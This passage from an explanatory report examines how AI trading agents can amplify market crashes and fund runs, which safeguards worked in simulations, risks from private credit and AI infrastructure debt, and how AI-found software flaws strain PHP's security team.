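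Buying AI from several companies may not help much. Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of seven models and found that the more capable pairs behaved more similarly, while it made no significant difference whether both models came from the same company. This is suggestive, but because the pairs share models, they contain much less independent information than 21 separate observations would. The floor also depends on the size of the errors (σ²), not just their correlation (ρ). If better models make more similar but smaller errors, the floor could fall as models improve. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give no figures on whether the errors shrink, so it remains unclear whether better models raise the floor.

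They then simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders shared the market with traders who bought and sold at random. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. With only AI traders, the remaining error was about 1.3 to 2.1. The AI traders' similar behaviour helped here because they had sound information and all pushed the price towards the true value.

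The result reversed when every AI trader read the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset was worth far less than it was. Pricing then got worse as the number of AI traders increased. In markets with only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times that in markets with only random traders. Depending on the model, between 42% and 68% of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all orders under ordinary mixed commentary.

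Random traders are a lenient comparison, though, because they don't read anything and so can't be misled. People who read only unanimous false commentary throughout the experiment might have done just as badly. Ross and colleagues had no human traders, so they can't say how much of the damage is specific to AI. They do show that the benefit of AI traders depends on the quality of the information those traders share.

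### How many agents it takes to crash a market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tried to find how many AI agents (programs that decide on trades and carry them out by themselves) must behave similarly to cause a crash. They first recorded how three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) traded in 108 market situations. Then they simulated a market with up to 800 agents that made the same choices as the models.

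Each agent held 300 shares of a stock worth $100 and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders, who knew the true value, bought whenever the price fell below it, and bought faster the further the price fell. Wang and Saxena called any fall to at least 5% below the true value a flash crash.

In a market without AI agents, one false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results, because all three usually sold everything they held when they saw the headline.

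This apparent threshold is closer to a steep curve, according to a rough calculation from the simulation's settings. The traders who know the true value buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is too low, so the price falls until their buying matches the selling. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means 200 shares a second, which should lower the price by $2.50, and in the simulation such a sale lowered it by 2.6%. The 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares between them, but they sell within about four minutes, at up to 500 shares a second, which is enough for a fall of about $6. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, because each agent sells all its shares in one order and the market absorbs orders less easily when prices are swinging.

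More agents therefore mean a steadily deeper fall, and the crash rate jumps when the fall passes the 5% threshold that Wang and Saxena chose to define a crash. Once the selling ends, the price recovers within minutes. The price falls because the agents sell so quickly, since the market could absorb the same number of shares over a longer period. Spreading the sales out helps. When agents made decisions at intervals anywhere between one and ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still crashed it in 97%.

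### When falling prices cause more selling

The headline experiment involves little feedback, because the agents sell in response to the news whatever the price does. A feedback loop appears when agents sell because the price has fallen. Without a headline, the three models reacted differently to price changes. Luna never traded on them, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its shares were already losing money, and Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought.

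Wang and Saxena tested this with a large outside sale that, without any agents, lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in 2010. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%. The same number of Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8%, and Luna agents made no difference.

In a simple feedback-loop model of the market, nearly doubling the fall corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.47. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.74. Both approximate gains are below 1, so the disturbance grows but does not sustain itself. The higher gain with more frequent decisions also suggests that faster AI would amplify falls more.

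Wang and Saxena also varied the number of traders who buy when the price is too low, which lets us compare AI's effect on weak and strong markets. The figures below are for a moderate sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, with DeepSeek agents.

| Traders who buy when the price is too low | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents | Added by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.9 points |
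| Standard number | 2.6% | 6.6% | 4.0 points |
| Half as many | 5.1% | 18.0% | 12.9 points |

The same agents added fourteen times as much to the fall in the weakest market as in the strongest. The ball-and-valley model predicts this kind of pattern, and this more specific simulation of markets also produces it.

Whether AI amplifies a price fall depends on the model and how people set it up, as well as on how weak the market is. Luna agents did not deepen these falls, but the headline crashed even the strongest market when there were 400 DeepSeek agents. When Wang and Saxena told some Luna agents to act for investors who follow price trends, those agents began to sell into falling prices too.

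### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that operate outside the language model. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A confirmation rule lets agents act on a headline only if a second source supports it. They compared these safeguards with the pause that US exchanges already use. Under that rule, a large stock cannot trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

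The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Moderate sale | Crash on the scale of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Existing exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmation rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
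| Freeze, loss limit and confirmation rule | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze was the best single safeguard because it worked whatever had caused the fall. Confirmation prevented the agents from reacting to the false headline but did not help when they were reacting to prices. Confirmation would also be less reliable in real markets than in the simulation, since a second outlet might copy the first. In runs where the confirmation rule failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed 88% of the time. Adding the freeze and the loss limit prevented all of those crashes.

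The existing trading pause never started in the 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents. The sales arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price and the gap between them stayed too small to trigger it. The pause did start in the larger crash, where it prevented about half of the extra fall.

Stop-loss orders, a common protection, made matters much worse. A stop-loss order automatically sells an investor's shares once the price drops to a set level. When all 400 agents used one at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed the price past other agents' limits, which triggered more sales. The loop gain had presumably risen above 1, and the selling could continue until the agents had nothing left to sell. A stop-loss is sensible for one investor, but when many investors use the same limit, halting trading at that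 limit is safer than selling.

The freeze also triggers when there is no shock. In a calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. Over a full US trading day, that would mean about four unnecessary halts for DeepSeek and sixteen for Gemini. A higher trigger level reduces the number of unnecessary halts but also provides less protection.

Some of these protections already exist for other trading programs. US rules require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published academic designs for AI trading agents and found no description of a halt that works without waiting for the language model. This is worrying if people copy the designs unchanged, although most are research prototypes,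 and an agent trading through a real broker should still face the broker's limits.

### Why investors run on sound funds

Share prices can recover once selling stops, but a fund that has sold its assets cheaply to pay departing investors can't get those assets back. Runs on funds and banks are therefore closer to tipping in the strict sense than flash crashes are.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a simulated fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them can choose whether to redeem their share, which means taking their money out now, or to stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money, the fund must sell 1.25 worth of assets, because quick sales fetch poor prices, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, staying pays:

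2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

Here θ measures how strong the fund's investments are (economists call this its fundamentals). For three values of θ, the formula gives the following payoffs.

| Strength θ | Staying pays, if nobody else redeems | Staying pays, if the other 29 redeem | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Redeem |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Depends on the others |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

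Investors should leave below a strength of 0.5 and stay above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between these values, a run happens only if investors expect one. If they all expect calm, everyone stays and does well, but if they all expect a run, each is right to leave, and their leaving causes the run. At a strength of 0.60, staying is worthwhile as long as fewer than 20 others redeem.

Anand and colleagues let two kinds of AI play this game. The first was Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error, updating its estimate of what each action is worth after every result. In the simplest version of the game, the Q-learning investors coordinated very well, all redeeming when the strength was below about 0.56 and all staying invested when it was higher.

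The researchers then added the risk of default. Staying in a fund now paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The Q-learning investors began to run even on funds so strong that staying was the better choice regardless of what other investors did.

For example, suppose a fund has a strength of 0.80 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 2 in four cases out of five, an average of 1.6, while redeeming pays 1. Each new result has a weight of 10% in the program's estimate, so every default lowers the estimate by a tenth, and five in a row bring it from 1.6 to below 1. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts for 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate falls below 1, the investor redeems and rarely tries staying again, so the estimate is rarely corrected. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark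 Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The investor's departure also makes staying less attractive for everyone else.

The result depends on how the programs learn. In these simulations, they experiment less and less as training continues. Anand and colleagues say that constant experimentation would correct the bias but is unrealistic because experimenting is costly. Smaller losses in a default reduced the bias, and slower learning delayed it. A trading firm that tested its programs for this bias could probably remove much of it, but the firm might not look for it because the programs learn to stay at first and begin to run only much later.

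The second kind of AI was a language model, DeepSeek R1, which made each decision by reasoning about the rules of the game. It multiplied each payoff by its probability and compared the totals, so the chance of default made almost no difference. It did not learn from earlier rounds, so it could not overreact to bad ones. When staying was clearly the best choice, every copy of the model stayed.

In the middle range, the copies disagreed even though they all had identical instructions. They correctly worked out how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, but made different assumptions about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to cooperate and stayed, while others prepared for the worst and redeemed. When the researchers gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, the copies all adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if the estimate was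 below a certain level, which made their behaviour much more predictable.

### When language models run too

Another study gives reason to doubt that language models are safer than Q-learning, as they appear to be in this experiment. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. The bank would survive if enough depositors kept their money in it. Across five runs with each of seven language models, the bank failed 27 times out of 35 (77%).

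The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the bank could either survive or fail, similar to the middle range in the fund experiment. Neither study found language models starting a run on an institution that could survive everyone leaving. The depositors also saw the bank's condition after each round, so early withdrawals could prompt others to withdraw, whereas each investor in the fund experiment made a single decision.

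The outcome also depended on the model. With four of the seven models, the bank failed in all five runs, while with the DeepSeek model it survived every time. Anand and colleagues used only a DeepSeek model, so their language-model investors may have been unusually calm. But the DeepSeek model that kept the bank alive failed all five runs of a related test, in which lenders decided whether to renew a loan. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a model that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another.

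Fu and colleagues also tried ways to prevent the runs. When depositors could form a group whose members committed to keep their money in the bank for a time, the failure rate fell to 26%. Paying depositors to stay helped less, partly because the promised payments added to what the bank owed. Commitments worked best when they came early, before withdrawals had started to trigger more withdrawals. The simulation did not include deposit insurance or emergency loans from central banks, which are older remedies for runs on real banks.

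### From simulations to real markets

The danger today depends on how much trading people have handed to AI. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly and that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility, but her most immediate concern was cyberattacks. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had similarly judged that firms had not yet used AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system, according to Bruce's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

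Small investors may be adopting AI agents faster. By September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents can trade, according to Wang and Saxena. In a simulated market five times as deep as their standard one, 1,500 agents, or about 1% of Robinhood's number, were enough for a false headline to cause a crash in every run. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock. To match the simulation, 1,500 real accounts would together have to hold $45 million of one company's shares and act on the same model's decisions. This seems more plausible for a small company that has suddenly become popular than for the market as a whole.

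Older forms of AI are already common in trading. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues write that programs based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. They do not say how many of these programs learn as simply as their simulated Q-learning investors do. They want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use. Without such data, nobody can tell whether real traders resemble the simulated ones that pulled their money out of sound funds.

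Simulations can't supply this information, and they have other limits. None of the experiments compared AI with human traders under the same conditions, so they can't be used to estimate marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. In Wang and Saxena's market, the traders whose buying restores the price always know the true value and never run out of money, whereas a real panic can leave such buyers short of cash. Recovery is therefore built into the simulation, which could not have shown a crash that lasted or spread to banks. In other ways, the simulations may exaggerate the danger, because owners of real agents can switch them off after losses, and other firms can profit by buying what the agents sell too cheaply.

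The wider research on AI trading has similar gaps. In *Agentic Trading* (2026), Xia, You and colleagues surveyed 185 studies and found only 80 that tested an AI system's actual trading decisions in a simulated, historical or live market. Just 47 of those explicitly included trading costs. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is now building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Their *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules. This should help separate the effect of language models from that of automation, although it still leaves out people.

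Much of the policy discussion is about circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. Breeden raised the possibility of similar guardrails, or kill switches, that would limit or halt trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Anand and colleagues favour circuit breakers because they work whatever kind of AI is trading. Events in 2010 offer some support for this, since prices began to recover after the futures exchange's automatic system paused trading for five seconds. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that how a circuit breaker is triggered matters a great deal, because one that compares the price with its five-minute average can miss a crash that develops over four minutes.

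A pause in share trading gives buyers time to arrive, but funds are harder to protect with a pause, because investors who know a fund may suspend withdrawals have a reason to take their money out first. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from US money-market funds that were close to being allowed to suspend withdrawals, and regulators removed that power in 2023.

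## Private credit, share prices and the AI investment boom

AI can strain the financial system even when people make all the trades. It competes with existing companies, which may then fail to repay their debts. AI companies also increasingly borrow the money they need for data centres and chips.

### Loans outside the banks

In private credit, investment funds rather than banks lend directly to companies. The borrowers often already have a lot of debt, and many belong to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. The global market is worth about $1.8 trillion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *One-Off Hits Threaten Confidence in Private Credit, Bailey Warns* (2026).

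Private credit loans are rarely traded, so they usually have no market price. In her April speech *This time is different?*, Breeden (2026) warned that valuations may lag behind reality and that lending standards had weakened. She called the debt in this market a "layer cake" because the company, the fund that lends to it and the private equity firm that owns it may all have borrowed.

Suppose a company worth 100 has borrowed 60 from a private credit fund, which raised 30 from its investors and borrowed 30 from a bank. If the company fails after losing half its value, its owners lose their entire stake of 40. The fund gets back 50, so its investors lose 10 of their 30. The bank loses nothing unless the company's value falls below 30. But if the owners borrowed to buy their stake, their lenders may already face losses. Outsiders can't easily see how much loss each group would absorb before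 the next one loses money.

The Bank of England had already linked this market to AI in March. Investors were worried about the quality of private credit loans, partly because some had gone to software and services companies that AI might disrupt, according to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Many were asking for their money back, and some funds had restricted withdrawals. The committee judged that the effect on UK financial stability had been limited so far. In her speech, Breeden didn't mention software borrowers, and she treated private credit and the high share prices of AI companies as separate risks. On 22 April she said weakness in private credit could become a "crunch" like the banking crisis of 2008, according to MPA's *Bank of England officials sound an increasingly worried tone*.

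### How fear of AI could cause defaults

Tony Yoseloff, chief investment officer of the hedge fund firm Davidson Kempner, said in Hong Kong in November that about a third of US private credit loans in the past few years went to software companies (reported in 金融界, *AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力! 多家对冲基金警告*, 2026). He blamed high interest rates and inflated valuations as well as software, and warned that a large amount of debt falls due in 2027 and 2028.

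Those dates matter because companies often repay one loan by taking out another. A lender considering a new five-year loan in 2027 has to guess whether customers will still pay for the software in 2032, when AI may let them write their own. If enough lenders guess that they won't, a company can run out of money while its sales are still growing. AI could therefore cause defaults before it takes any customers from software companies. *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) reported in October that lending to software companies owned by private equity firms had already declined. Fewer takeovers would also reduce this lending, so AI may not be the cause.

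The fear could also hurt borrowers that AI does not threaten. Breeden cites the economist George Akerlof's "lemons" problem, in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans, and expects one borrower in ten to fail and repay only half of what it borrowed. A lender that can identify that borrower can turn it away and charge the others 8%, but one that can't has to charge everyone 14.4%. Some sound companies can't afford that rate, so lenders' fear of failures can cause more companies to fail.

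### A worked example of forced selling

Debt can turn a modest loss into a much larger one. Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100 and has promised its bank to keep its debt below 85% of their value. Investors become more worried about AI, and the assets fall by 3%, to 97.

| Fund's debt | Debt as a share of assets after the 3% fall | Assets the fund must sell | Fall in prices that would force a sale |
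|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 82.5% | None | 5.9% |
| 84 | 86.6% | 10.3 | 1.2% |

The fund with debt of 84 has to sell over a tenth of its assets after a 3% fall. Repaying debt with the proceeds shrinks its assets as well as its debt, so the ratio improves slowly.

Once a fund is at its limit, each further 1% fall in prices forces it to sell about 5.7% of its assets. If many funds are in this position and prices drop by 0.1% for every 1% of their assets they sell, the loop gain is about 0.57, and the selling deepens the original 3% fall to about 5.4%. If prices dropped by 0.18% instead, the gain would be just above 1 and the selling would keep itself going.

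After a total fall of 5.4%, funds with debt of 80 are still just within their limit. If the first fall had been 3.3%, the total would have reached about 6.1%, and these more cautious funds would have had to sell too. The damage depends on the funds' debt and the number of buyers, as well as on the news about AI.

The example fits a hedge fund that buys shares with borrowed money better than it fits a private credit fund. A private credit fund may keep valuing its loans at 100 for months, and its bank can agree to overlook a breach. This delay helps if the loans recover, but if they don't, the losses may come to light all at once.

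### Withdrawals and defaults so far

Most private credit funds don't let investors leave early. The main exceptions are US funds sold to wealthy individuals, which typically let investors withdraw up to 5% of the fund each quarter. The cap prevents a sudden run like the ones that Anand and colleagues simulated. But if investors with 20% of the money all ask to leave, the last of them wait over a year. Investors with doubts therefore have a reason to ask early, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) points out.

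In the second quarter of 2026, withdrawals from 52 such funds exceeded new investment for the first time, and the funds held back $10.7 billion of requests. These figures deserve some caution because they come from an AI-assisted news site's summary of research at the Wharton business school (The Culled Criterion, *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall*). In August, defaults at several of the largest lenders were at their worst since 2021, yet the industry was on course for a record year of fundraising (Randall, 2026, *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*). By November, an analyst thought conditions were beginning to stabilise (Kelly, 2026, *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line*). A survey that month found that demand for private credit was holding firm, although investors had become more cautious (Randall, 2026, *Private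 credit demand holds firm, but investors are growing cautious*).

The latest default figures don't point to AI as the main cause. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that the investment bank Houlihan Lokey found defaults rose from 0.8% of the money lent in the second quarter to 1.5% in the third. About 98% of the increase came from breaches of covenants, which are loan conditions such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. Lenders often waive or renegotiate covenants, so a breach is an early warning that may not lead to a loss.

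Healthcare companies had the highest default rate, at 4.6% of the money lent, followed by consumer companies at 2.5%. Most of the healthcare defaults were at groups that had borrowed to buy other providers. They were generally not shrinking, but their debt had grown faster than their earnings, and higher interest costs exposed the problem. AI also does not seem to have caused the three defaults that the Bank of England highlighted, at a British mortgage lender, a US car-loan business and a car-parts maker, which the Bank blames on heavy debt, weak lending standards and opaque finances.

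So far, AI has done more to make investors nervous about private credit than to stop borrowers from paying. But software borrowers may still default in large numbers when their loans fall due in 2027 and 2028.

### Borrowing to build AI

Until 2025, AI companies could pay for most of their investment from their own income. Then the cost of data centres outgrew that income, and they turned to outside investors and lenders. The five largest spenders, which investors call hyperscalers, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of 2025 they accounted for only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt, which is debt from companies with good credit ratings. By early May 2026 they had issued over 15% of that year's new investment-grade debt, according to the Bank's July report.

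The Bank of England estimates that their bond sales will exceed $305 billion this year, more than double last year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their total debts and commitments, including those that don't appear on their balance sheets, now exceed $4 trillion.

Most hyperscalers have good credit ratings and little debt for their size, so their borrowing alone doesn't make them fragile. The companies' dependence on one another is a greater concern, because some technology companies invest in AI companies that then buy their products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come in from outside. If the developer later struggles, the chipmaker could lose both a customer and its investment.

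Much of the debt also lasts for over ten years, but a data centre can become outdated sooner if it can't support the latest chips. The building backing the loan might then be worth much less than the loan.

Whether Anthropic can meet its spending commitments depends largely on how fast it grows, which nobody can forecast with much confidence. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments and $17 billion in quarterly revenue, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, total sales would exceed the commitments within two years. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and the company has other costs.

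### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political limits on data centres, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

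Unlike in the Flash Crash of 2010, prices did not recover the same afternoon. On 4 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, slightly lower than a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). If investors conclude that AI companies will earn less than they had hoped, an ordinary repricing should also lower share prices and keep them down until the outlook improves. The lack of a recovery therefore does not show that the market had crossed a threshold beyond which selling sustains itself.

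According to the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds cut their borrowing, which amplified the market moves, but the effects on other markets were limited. Leveraged exchange-traded funds can also be forced to sell. They use debt or similar contracts to multiply their investors' daily gains and losses. A fund that doubles them must sell after a fall to keep its holdings at twice its investors' money. In June such funds held about $200 billion of US shares. If all of them doubled returns and their shares fell by 5.5%, they would have to sell about $11 billion worth that day. That is enough to deepen the fall, but it is small compared with the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds.

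The fall also came after the chip index had gained 97% in the first half of the year, so losing a quarter from its June level would have left it almost 50% up since January. On this evidence, the autumn fall looks like a repricing that forced selling made somewhat worse.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This is limited evidence of resilience, because the quarter ended before the falls began and the AI build-out accounted for part of the growth. In Europe, optimism about AI has partly offset the damage from high energy prices, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The boom is therefore protecting the economy against other shocks, and a collapse in AI investment would remove that protection when it was needed.

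Bank of England staff have modelled a much larger fall, in which US shares lose 45% of their value over six quarters and companies pay an extra 3.5 percentage points to borrow. UK output falls by 2.2%. Higher borrowing costs cause about half of that drop, and lower share prices just over a third. UK banks could withstand it, since they have passed tests of worse conditions. But the scenario assumes that government bond markets keep working. If hedge funds with losses on AI shares had to sell government bonds as well, the damage could be much greater.

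### Trigger or source of fragility

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) identifies five sources of systemic risk in finance, including debt and investments that are hard to sell quickly. It focuses on how banks and investors use AI, and mentions the high valuations of AI companies only in a footnote. Less than a year later, the Bank of England was treating the financing of AI as a major risk. The Bank now distinguishes between existing weaknesses that AI can trigger, such as too much debt, and new ones that it can create, such as stock markets that depend on a few companies.

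Private credit mostly belongs in the first group. Without AI, the funds would still hold opaque loans to indebted companies, and high interest rates could still cause losses, as they seem to have done in healthcare. The data-centre debts belong in the second group because they would not exist without AI, though a crisis there could be triggered by something unrelated to AI, such as an energy shock or an interruption to chip production in East Asia.

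To make private credit safer, a regulator could limit debt and require better information about the loans, whatever happens to AI. For AI companies, the regulator would also need to know who has promised to pay whom, and whether those promises depend on the same forecast of AI revenue.

A lender can be exposed to both problems. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Lending to both AI and software companies could work as a hedge. If AI does well, the data centres can pay their debts while some software companies struggle, and if it disappoints, the reverse may happen. But the hedge fails if AI becomes very capable and very cheap. Software companies would lose customers, AI companies would have to cut prices, and a fund that had lent to both could lose money on both.

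## Software flaws found faster than they can be fixed

When Breeden spoke about AI and finance in June, cyberattacks were her most immediate concern. Many cyberattacks exploit a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended. Finding serious flaws used to take rare skill and a lot of time, which held back both attackers and defenders. AI has made finding them much faster and easier, but somebody still has to check each flaw, write a fix and get people to install it.

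### From discovery to installation

In a well-run project, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who look after the code. The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a fix. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, under an embargo, until the maintainers publish the fix along with an entry in CVE, a shared public catalogue of flaws. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the fix.

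Publishing a fix also starts a race between attackers and the sites that need to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose half of the sites that still need the fix install it each week. If attackers take four weeks to work out an attack, 6% of sites are still exposed when the attack is ready. If they take four days, two-thirds are exposed, and if they take an hour, nearly all are. So AI could do a lot of damage by speeding up attackers, even if it never found a new flaw.

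The people who fix software flaws were overstretched before AI. PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of websites, and a small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles its security. In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) notes that the foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, has said bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

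Installing fixes is an even weaker step. According to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), about 1.5 million of 2.6 million servers surveyed by the firm Censys reported running a version of PHP that had no fix. Some may get fixes from their operating system's supplier, so the figure probably overstates the problem. But many old servers have no one maintaining them. A researcher quoted in Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) said many organisations learn about a forgotten PHP server only when an attacker finds it.

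Old software caused emergencies long before AI could find flaws. In September 2014, Stéphane Chazelas discovered Shellshock, a flaw about 25 years old in Bash, a program that many of the world's servers used. The maintainers published a fix within 12 days, but it was incomplete, so they had to publish more.

### Why a nearly full queue is fragile

Queueing theory has a simple formula for a team that deals with flaws one at a time, when they arrive at random and some take much longer than others:

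average delay = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both in flaws per week, and the delay runs from the arrival of a report to the finished fix. Multiplying the delay by the arrivals gives the average number of flaws in the queue, including the one the team is working on. For a team that can fix 100 flaws a week, the results are:

| Flaws arriving per week | Average delay | Average number in the queue |
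|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (about 8 hours) | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (about a day and a half) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 a week |

Four extra flaws a week add about two hours to the delay if the team already receives 80 a week, but more than five days if it already receives 95. The team uses its idle time to catch up after a bad week, and at 95 flaws a week it has very little left.

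If more than 100 flaws arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit. It starts to shrink as soon as arrivals fall below capacity, so this isn't tipping in the strict sense. But the backlog can shrink very slowly. After a year at 110 arrivals a week, about 520 flaws are waiting, and if arrivals then drop to 95 a week, the team needs two years to clear them.

Exhaustion could turn this into a tipping point. If overwork drives out enough people to cut the team's capacity to 90, the team can no longer keep up with the 95 arrivals it used to manage. The backlog keeps growing after the surge ends, and more people may leave.

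Real teams deal with the most dangerous flaws first, so they can respond to an emergency quickly even when the average delay is very long. But they can only do this once somebody has read the report and recognized the emergency.

### Cheap reports and expensive checks

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) says that AI has made security reports much easier to write and that PHP gets far more of them than it used to. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, didn't reproduce or weren't security flaws. Daubois doesn't say how many of the 106 came from AI, and people sent plenty of bad reports before AI. But he says that ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

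The strain extends beyond PHP. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, reviews security notices published through it, and Daubois says some of these reviews now take weeks. PHP avoids this wait because it can issue its own CVE entries, but many smaller projects can't.

Under the formula, help from AI can shorten delays as sharply as extra work lengthens them. For the team with 99 arrivals a week and a delay of a week, AI tools that raised capacity by a tenth would cut the delay to about 15 hours. If seven in eight reports were invalid, as in PHP's figures, a filter that stopped half of the invalid ones before anyone read them would cut the delay to under four hours.

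PHP's team already uses AI to test whether reported attacks work and to group reports with the same underlying cause. OpenAI gave it access to Daybreak Red, a tool for approved defenders that does both. People still make every decision and write or review every patch. That is a sensible rule for software this important, but it means that human attention still limits how quickly flaws can be fixed.

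### The PHP emergency

In 2024, a developer who was fixing a problem from the external audit noticed signs of a deeper one. The security team proposed several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the problem, and the few people who understood that part of the code had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation now calls "a structural failure".

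The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August it reported that the old problem let an attacker take over a server without a password, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz, another security firm that used AI, reported a second way to exploit the problem on 24 August. The two resulting flaws became known as PHP2Shell. Fixing the problem became the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who worked around the clock and through weekends.

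AI proved that the weakness was dangerous, but it did not create the weakness and was not the first to find it. That proof was apparently hard to get even with AI, since the foundation had already had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that year.

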